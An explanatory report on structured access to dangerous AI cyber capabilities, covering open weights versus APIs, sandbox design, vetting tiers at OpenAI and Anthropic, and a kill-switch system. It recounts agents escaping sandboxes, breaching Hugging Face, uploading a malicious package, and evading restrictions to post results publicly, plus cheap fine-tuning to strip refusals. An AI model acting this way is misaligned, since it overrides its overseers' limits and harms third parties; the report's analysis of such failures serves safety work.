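# Controlled access to dangerous AI capabilities through sandboxes and provider oversight

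## What is controlled access, and why would a developer choose it?

Controlled access, also called structured access, means letting people use an AI model only through an interface its developer runs, on conditions the developer sets. The developer keeps the model on its own servers or a cloud company's, decides who may send requests, and can stop answering them. Companies have offered language models this way since 2020, mostly on loose conditions. In 2026 some tightened them sharply because their newest models had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

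Suppose the maintainer of a popular file-transfer program gives a model the program's source code and asks it to find any flaw that would let a stranger run commands on the machine, and to explain how to trigger it. The maintainer wants to fix the flaw and needs the trigger to test the repair. The next day, a thief copies the code from the project's public website and sends the same request. An answer that helps the maintainer test the repair would also help the thief break in.

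A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for good-faith work. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives an example from biology. The question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine designer or from someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. A filter that has only the text to go on may refuse the designer or help the attacker. Asking for a reason helps little, since an attacker can type "I maintain this project" as easily as the maintainer can. Wybitul therefore proposes getting the missing information from outside the conversation, for example from an identity check or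 a professional certificate. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul did not test it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts security work into four classes for its model Claude Fable 5. It prohibits some work outright, such as writing ransomware, and aims not to restrict benign work, such as patching and log analysis. Between these are low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). According to Anthropic, only context separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work, namely who is doing it and under what authorisation. On its generally available models, Anthropic lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but its filters may interrupt a user who wants to validate an exploit. When code is public, having a copy doesn't show that a user owns it,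 so a thief who asks for help finding and exploiting a flaw will probably get help finding it, unless the flaw is unusually hard to find.

### Weights and interfaces

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, some standard software and enough hardware can run the model. Most users never handle the file. They use a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model through a server and receive the answer. The provider, the company that runs the model, can filter inputs and outputs, keep a log, and close a user's account.

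These safeguards don't stop someone who holds the weights. The filters are separate programs that the holder can choose not to run, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call disabling them trivial. Removing the refusals trained into the model itself takes slightly more work. The holder fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on examples of compliance with harmful requests until the refusals fade. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite one experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed roughly a hundred examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the attacker doesn't need to collect the examples, because the model will write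 them when prompted.

Llama 2 is now an old and fairly small model. The largest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But if just one of those actors strips the safeguards and posts the result, everyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

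A person using a model through an API can normally change only the text they send it. Some people find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past the safeguards, but the provider can then repair the filter and ban the account. However, some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore includes limits on fine-tuning among its access restrictions.

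A provider can also withdraw a model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues compare with GPT-4o and that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

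### Shevlane's account of structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out a theory of controlled access based on two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what purposes, and how much. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model as it is and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or making their own version of it. Without these, users could get around the use controls by retraining the model or passing it on without conditions. Reproduction includes distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the old one. Limiting the number of requests makes this harder.

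Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same result by publishing some of the information and withholding the rest. That works for facts, such as medical records, but no partial release of practical know-how gives the recipient enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot model, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that makes it produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users could either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and get full use of the model. Structured access lets people use the tool in permitted ways while the developer keeps the information needed to rebuild it.

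In principle, a developer could control a model that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane describes methods for encrypting the weights so that they need a secret key, and for making a network so sensitive that any alteration ruins it. He judged that this would be difficult, and the developer still could not monitor what the local copy was doing. A cloud service makes it easier to control both alteration and use. The user has no copy to alter, and the developer can set different rules for different users, check whether people follow them and change them later. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter summary by Shevlane, ties this last advantage to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are plain it is too late to reverse them. A developer that sees harmful effects can still narrow or withdraw access, but it cannot take back answers already given, such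 as a working exploit that a thief has obtained.

Shevlane also addressed the criticism that controlled access concentrates power in the hands of AI developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. This reply depends on such bodies existing, and when he wrote, OpenAI decided for itself which applications of its model GPT-3 to permit.

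Shevlane's main example of structured access was GPT-3. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-2, in stages in 2019, smaller versions first, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything and anyone could modify them. According to The Decoder, the engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that others could easily replicate the work but that the precedent might prove useful. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and gave approved applicants access through an API. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (spam, for instance) and those it judged case by case.

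### From open weights to full withholding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with weights, data and code. For dangerous capabilities, there are about five practical choices.

| Option | What outsiders get | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A copy to run, study and alter | Recall, monitoring, and any block that a holder wants to remove |
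| Staged release ending in open weights | Supervised use for a few, later a copy for all | Early use by most people; after the last stage, the same controls as above |
| API open to anyone who signs up | Answers, subject to filters and rules | Offline use and close study of the model's internals; some legitimate work that the filters stop |
| API for vetted users only | Answers, often with fewer blocks | The work of everyone who cannot pass the vetting |
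| Full withholding | Nothing | All outside use and research, including defence |

The two API rows are controlled access in the strict sense, and their restrictions sacrifice some benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues list these benefits: defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own infrastructure, hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their premises, researchers can study the model's internal workings, and speakers of neglected languages can tune it for themselves. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has a stake in the matter because it publishes open weights, co-wrote that framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same benefits. It says they may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, a condition that Tse and colleagues leave out when they cite the judgement.

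Z.ai took the staged route with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At first only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. After two weeks of safety evaluation with them Z.ai released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. Those two weeks could show Z.ai what its model was able to do, but they gave it no hold over later users. (How much a rival's restrictions still achieve once such weights are public is a separate question.)

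At the other end, Anthropic said in the same month that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff nonetheless used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Withholding a model from the public can thus leave one company with all of its benefits, along with whatever risks come from running it.

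Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest case for a middle course between withholding a model and releasing it openly. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, the head of the company's frontier red team, says that it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", and unlike earlier models it could also write the exploits. Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, and first gave it to about 40 companies so that they could repair their software. Mozilla used a preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. Mozilla would have had to find those flaws some other way if Anthropic had withheld the model altogether, and attackers could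 have started looking for them immediately if it had published the weights.

Developers have commercial as well as safety reasons to control access, since an API is a product. Shevlane noted that commercial factors partly explained OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Keeping a model's weights protects the developer's revenue as well as the public, so the decision to keep them is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

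### Four controls and three threats

A developer that chooses controlled access has four main controls. A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts which files, systems and networks the model can reach. Vetting means checking who users are and what they want the model for before giving them access. Blocking uses automated filters, called blocking classifiers, to scan requests and answers and stop those classified as dangerous. Monitoring means checking usage records for signs of misuse, so that the provider can investigate and close accounts.

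The most familiar threat is a malicious user who gets an account and asks for help with a crime. Anthropic has said that it blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Vetting, blocking and monitoring can all help against such users. A sandbox helps only partly, because a user can still copy the text of an exploit that the model writes inside it.

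An intruder uses access that the provider gave to someone else. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access to guess where the model was, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from another company. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, writes that they kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which he thought made a leak almost inevitable. Even careful vetting of those companies could not show Anthropic who was using the model. A thief who copied the model's weights would also escape the provider's other controls, though the *International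 AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

The remaining threat is the model itself, when it acts beyond its instructions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The testers were authorised to use the models and were running a legitimate evaluation, so vetting them would have revealed no reason to deny access. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard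 in such tests, so containment depended mostly on the barrier between the test machines and the internet.

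## What can a sandbox limit, and what can it not?

The barrier that a set-up error had left open in Anthropic's tests was one layer of a sandbox. Sandboxes matter most for AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run commands, read the results and choose the next step without a person prompting each one. The model usually runs on the provider's inference servers, the machines that compute its output, where it only produces text. A separate program extracts the commands from that text and runs them on another computer. The sandbox is that other computer and the rules on what it may access.

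### One authorised test, layer by layer

Suppose the maintainer of the file-transfer program wants an agent to attack a test copy and report any way to break in, and the provider runs the sandbox.

The provider starts by creating a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. The virtual machine contains the program's source code, a test server with invented files, and the usual testing tools. If the agent wrecks it, the provider deletes it and makes another. The agent can't access the real computer, or anyone else's virtual machine on it, unless it finds a flaw in the software that separates them.

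Inside the virtual machine, the agent uses a restricted account that lets it read the code and run the tools but not change the machine's security settings. The agent may need full control of the test server to prove that a flaw is serious, and the provider can grant that control on that server only.

Rules on outgoing network traffic let the agent connect only to the test server. They have to be kept outside the virtual machine so that an agent that takes over the machine still can't edit them. If the agent needs documentation from the web, the provider can put saved copies inside the boundary. OpenAI does this on a large scale when it trains models, using what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

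The agent also needs a password or access token to log in to the test server. A short-lived one works only on that server and expires when the test should end, say after two hours. If the agent leaves a copy in a file, whoever finds it next week can't use it. In 2026, OpenAI cut back on standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone needs them, in its research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

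Suppose the agent finds a flaw and tries to connect to the maintainer's real public server to see whether the attack works there too. The network rule blocks the connection. A log that the provider keeps out of the agent's reach records the attempt, and an automated monitor reading the log alerts a member of staff. That person can stop the work by shutting down the virtual machine or cutting the agent off from the model. If the agent makes no such attempt, the test finishes, the provider deletes the machine, and the maintainer receives a report with the flaw, a working exploit and a suggested fix.

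Several layers are safer than one only if they fail independently. When the virtual machines, the network filter and the logs all depend on the same service, a flaw in that service may defeat all of them. OpenAI says it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give an agent access to the internet.

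### Actions and information

The layers in this example all limit what the agent can do, but not what the maintainer can do with the report. The exploit is text, perhaps a few dozen lines, and it works against any server that runs the unrepaired program, including other people's servers. A thief posing as the maintainer with a copy of the public code can copy the exploit to a laptop and run it from there. The provider's logs will still show a test in which the agent broke no rules.

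A sandbox restricts actions taken inside it, but not the use of information or methods that people learn there. Someone who has read how to find a certain kind of flaw, or how to carry out a laboratory procedure, can use that method somewhere the provider has no control.

Information that has left a sandbox is hard to take back, as a harmless case at OpenAI shows. An internal model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code site, after spending an hour finding a way past its sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. According to a footnote to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon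 models* (2026), six successive record entries cited it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

The sandbox still deprives a thief of the agent's help in carrying out an attack. Real networks differ from test servers, so an attack developed in a sandbox often needs adapting before it works on a real target. An agent connected to the target can try something, read the error and try again, thousands of times if necessary. A thief who has only the text of the attack must do that work alone or give it to another agent, such as an open-weight model that no provider can cut off. So a sandbox probably offers more protection against a long intrusion into one particular company than against a single exploit for a program that millions of people run.

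A provider can also withhold part of the information, for example by giving the maintainer the repair without the exploit. But this blocks part of the output, and the maintainer would then have no way to test the repair.

### The containment failures of 2026

Sandboxes also failed to restrict actions several times in 2026. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI's technical report says the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true abilities and had relied on an isolated environment to contain them. While trying to solve the test, the models, mainly the research model, escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a website for sharing AI models and data.

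Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and made the incident public on July 21. OpenAI said the agents had not affected its own customers' data, products or services.

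OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Thousands of agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The tool detected the activity in June, but an alert can't prevent harm if the people who receive it let the work continue.

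After the incident, OpenAI paused the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and restarted them one by one under stricter isolation. It also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing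 cost of the work it covers.

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9 happened because nobody had closed the network connection. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the outlet's earlier story, which traces incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to misconfigurations by one outside testing firm, Irregular. In Anthropic's tests, someone needed to check beforehand that the network rules were in force, and stronger virtual machines would not have helped.

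Anthropic also had trouble with alarms. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long, the company says in a passage quoted on Alderson's personal blog. In October, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar policy, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

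A smaller failure on September 20 prompted OpenAI's policy. An agent in a training run that should have had no live internet access got through a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was trying to complete its assigned task of identifying the author of a blog post. The damage was slight, but two safeguards had failed. OpenAI had argued in advance that the run was safe because the model could not reach the internet, but it could. The run also did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

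OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved oddly while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second halt in three months, and it said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A network rule can't easily prevent such behaviour, because an agent that has to search live websites needs a connection, and allowing the connection doesn't determine how the agent will use it.

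Training resumed on October 1 without live internet access and with new blocking controls at two independent layers. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI set its own agents to attack the environment, and that they found flaws in nearly all of these connections that could give them some access to the internet. Engadget adds that some agents escaped from their virtual machines. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors whose software was at fault. These attacks were deliberate exercises, so they are less worrying than the July intrusion, but they suggest that a sandbox that has passed earlier tests may fail against the next model.

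Cutting models off from the internet completely places a heavy burden on developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whose remarks InfoCom relays, argued that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's stored copies of the web are a less disruptive compromise, which works for training because a training task rarely needs the current version of a page.

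By November, OpenAI had concluded that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models" (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It still relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. Once people are using the model for practical work, and the model therefore has access to more, OpenAI depends more on alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and on safeguards in the surrounding system. The company has an interest in presenting its new arrangements as adequate, but its conclusion that sandboxing alone is not enough is easy to believe because the evidence came from its own agents.

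### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. A job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends its number to the inference server, which checks whether the job still has permission to run. A researcher or a monitoring system can end the job through Control Room, and the servers then refuse its later requests.

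OpenAI put the check in the inference servers because research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly. If each team had to build a stop button into its own experiment, one would eventually be missing. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the servers run on a smaller number of uniform programs. After a stop order, output ends within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to remove this delay. If Control Room itself breaks down, the servers deny all requests, which engineers call failing closed. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt harmless research as well.

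The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. In September, a mechanism like this might have spared OpenAI much of the two and a half hours, since a monitor can order the stop without waiting for staff to agree. It would not have helped Hugging Face on July 12, because nobody at OpenAI knew that an attack was under way. Cutting off the model may also leave the research process running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, so a program that the agent has already started could continue until someone shuts it down. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

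### From test settings to customers

The Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's four incidents and the September escape all happened in testing or training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its released products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. The company is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible because it had switched safeguards off for the test. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often a released model would attack someone while working for an ordinary customer.

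Some of these weaknesses carry over to customers' sandboxes. Customers can misconfigure a network as easily as a professional testing firm can, and there are far more of them. They may also use the same virtual machine software in which OpenAI's agents found flaws. The persistence that led models to probe their sandboxes also helps make them useful on long tasks. The model that posted its speedrun method on GitHub was one that OpenAI had given to some of its staff for practical work. Earlier models generally stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI withdrew it and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something no one would have approved. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of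 the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

How much protection a customer's sandbox gives, and to whom, depends on who runs it. A provider that runs the sandbox can inspect the settings, read the logs and stop the work. The customer sees only the results and has to trust the provider about the rest, unless outsiders can check. So far, outsiders have seen rather little. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the July intrusion, OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excluded the alert staff had set aside in June and the discovery on July 19. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR, work inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces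 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying their access had "very narrow scopes". The assignments ITPro lists cover training, alignment and monitoring, but do not include an audit of customers' sandboxes.

When the agent works on the customer's own computers, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex can, the customer rather than the provider sets the network rules, keeps the logs and can test both. The provider sees the requests that reach its model, but it usually has to rely on the customer's word that a firewall is in place, even where it makes network controls a condition of access. The provider can refuse further output, but it can't shut down a program already running on the customer's machine. A sandbox that the customer runs protects an honest customer from the agent's mistakes, but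 it does almost nothing to protect other people from a dishonest customer, who can remove it.

Customers who also hold a model's weights can run it without the provider. Hugging Face's security staff did this after the attack. They had tried to analyse the attackers' code with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them, so they switched to the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on their own infrastructure. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, this also kept sensitive data about the attack in-house. No provider could have monitored or stopped them, and the same would be true of someone who stole a model's weights.

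A provider could instead sell finished results. The customer would submit a program and get back a list of flaws or a set of repairs, but could not prompt the model. The provider would control both the sandbox and everything that left it, so this arrangement could limit information as well as actions. A customer could not redirect the agent at someone else's network or ask it to turn a flaw into an exploit. The customer could check a repair by running it, but only the provider, or an assessor with access to its records, could verify what the agent had done or which flaws it had found but not reported.

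Even so, a repair shows where the flaw was, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from it to an exploit for servers that still run the old version. The thief with a copy of the file-transfer program could submit it and receive the same repair as the maintainer. To prevent that, the provider would need a way to confirm that people maintain the program before sending them results.

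## How are users vetted, and can a provider be sure who is using the model?

Vetting is meant to distinguish the maintainer of the file-transfer program from a thief who has copied its code. OpenAI and Anthropic run the largest vetting programmes in cybersecurity. OpenAI began in February 2026 with a scheme meant for many users and later added stricter levels. Anthropic began in April with a few dozen large organisations and then admitted more. By October both companies were using access tiers, or levels of permission, each with its own entry requirements and blocked uses.

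### From two pilots to two tiered programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. The model's automated monitors could interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI offered fewer interruptions to security professionals who verified their identity. In April it added tiers. Users who completed more verification got access to more capability, up to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike among the first participants.

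In August OpenAI split the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, and also covers developing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, who need further approval to use it. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

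Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its programme for Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that got access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Press reports put the number of organisations at about 40, and Anthropic later counted roughly 50. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the common factor is software whose failure would be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

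Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Even at the lower count, a small vetted group seems able to do a lot of defensive work. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and no company can examine that many applicants as closely as 200.

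Under a separate Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic had been blocking fewer requests from vetted security teams on its Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Mythos. On October 6 it merged this program with Glasswing, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The merged program kept the Cyber Verification Program name and has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members moved into the top tier, and Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) that they did not need fresh approval for the models they already used.

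### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The programme's rules repeatedly mention penetration testing and red teams. Penetration testing is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how a real attacker could get in. A red team does this for its own organisation or for clients, often imitating a particular kind of adversary. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that sets out the rules.

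| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Penetration testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
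| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration; description of the security work | The same, plus proof of a genuine testing practice | The same, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, seven-day keys, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
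| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

The tiers reflect how much harm a mistake in vetting could do. A dishonest member of the lowest tier still runs into many blocks, so Anthropic can decide in two days. Because a member of the top tier would run into very few, Anthropic limits that tier to a small number of people in each organisation, and it says that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company. Most power companies, for example, need help defending their grid, which Defense Access covers, rather than a model that will attack one.

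Some activity is off limits to everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a bank's red team that asks a dangerous question about biological viruses meets the same filters as anyone else.

### A small firm applies

A penetration-testing firm with six testers, for example, would need Red Team Access because its clients pay it to break into their systems and report how it got in, which requires writing exploits. If the firm uses Anthropic's Team plan, which many small businesses would choose, it must first move to the Enterprise plan or the API, because Team customers can get only Defense Access.

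One of the firm's administrators applies for the whole firm, supplying the firm's legal name, address and registration number, along with a passport or other photo ID. The administrator may also have to take a live selfie. The firm then has to show that it does this kind of work. The quickest way is to produce one of four credentials in its own name: a testing accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or a listing as one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers.

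A firm with none of these must meet more conditions. It must have formally been in business for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. At least two of its testers need certificates in offensive security, such as the OSCP. It must also provide a document from the past 12 months, which can be a client reference or a redacted contract or test report. Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee approval.

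The firm also attests that it has the required security controls. Putting them in place may be the most expensive step for a firm of six people. A tester who works on a personal laptop needs one that the firm controls, and everyone needs a background check. Nobody can edit the application after the administrator submits it. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks but says that high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits.

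After approval, the administrator still has to create a separate workspace (a part of the account with its own members and settings), add the testers and turn on the tier there. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75, even one who never runs a test. If the firm exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. A firm of six is unlikely to reach the limit, but a large consultancy could lock out its whole red team by adding one person too many.

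The firm still cannot use the model for its clients, because the first approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent research into vulnerabilities. To test a client's network, the firm has to register a managed service, which takes about another week. The firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer signs off. The firm's own staff must use the model and review the results, and clients get only finished work, such as a report. A second service needs another approval.

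A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days and keep using the public models in the meantime. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives the reasons for refusal, which can exclude an honest firm because of its location or clients. Anthropic considers whether an organisation's main business is defence, whether its identity can be confirmed, and whether a government could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers are more likely to use the capabilities for other purposes.

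### How Daybreak Red differs

OpenAI's application process also starts with a form. Persona, an identity verification company, then emails the applicant to confirm business details. OpenAI also checks whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Approval for Blue does not carry over to Red, and a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval for either. As with Anthropic, the special access is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects.

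Red customers must use single sign-on, meaning staff sign in through their employer's central system and have no separate OpenAI password. A tester who leaves can no longer sign in to the model once the employer closes their central account, so this safeguard depends on the employer closing it promptly.

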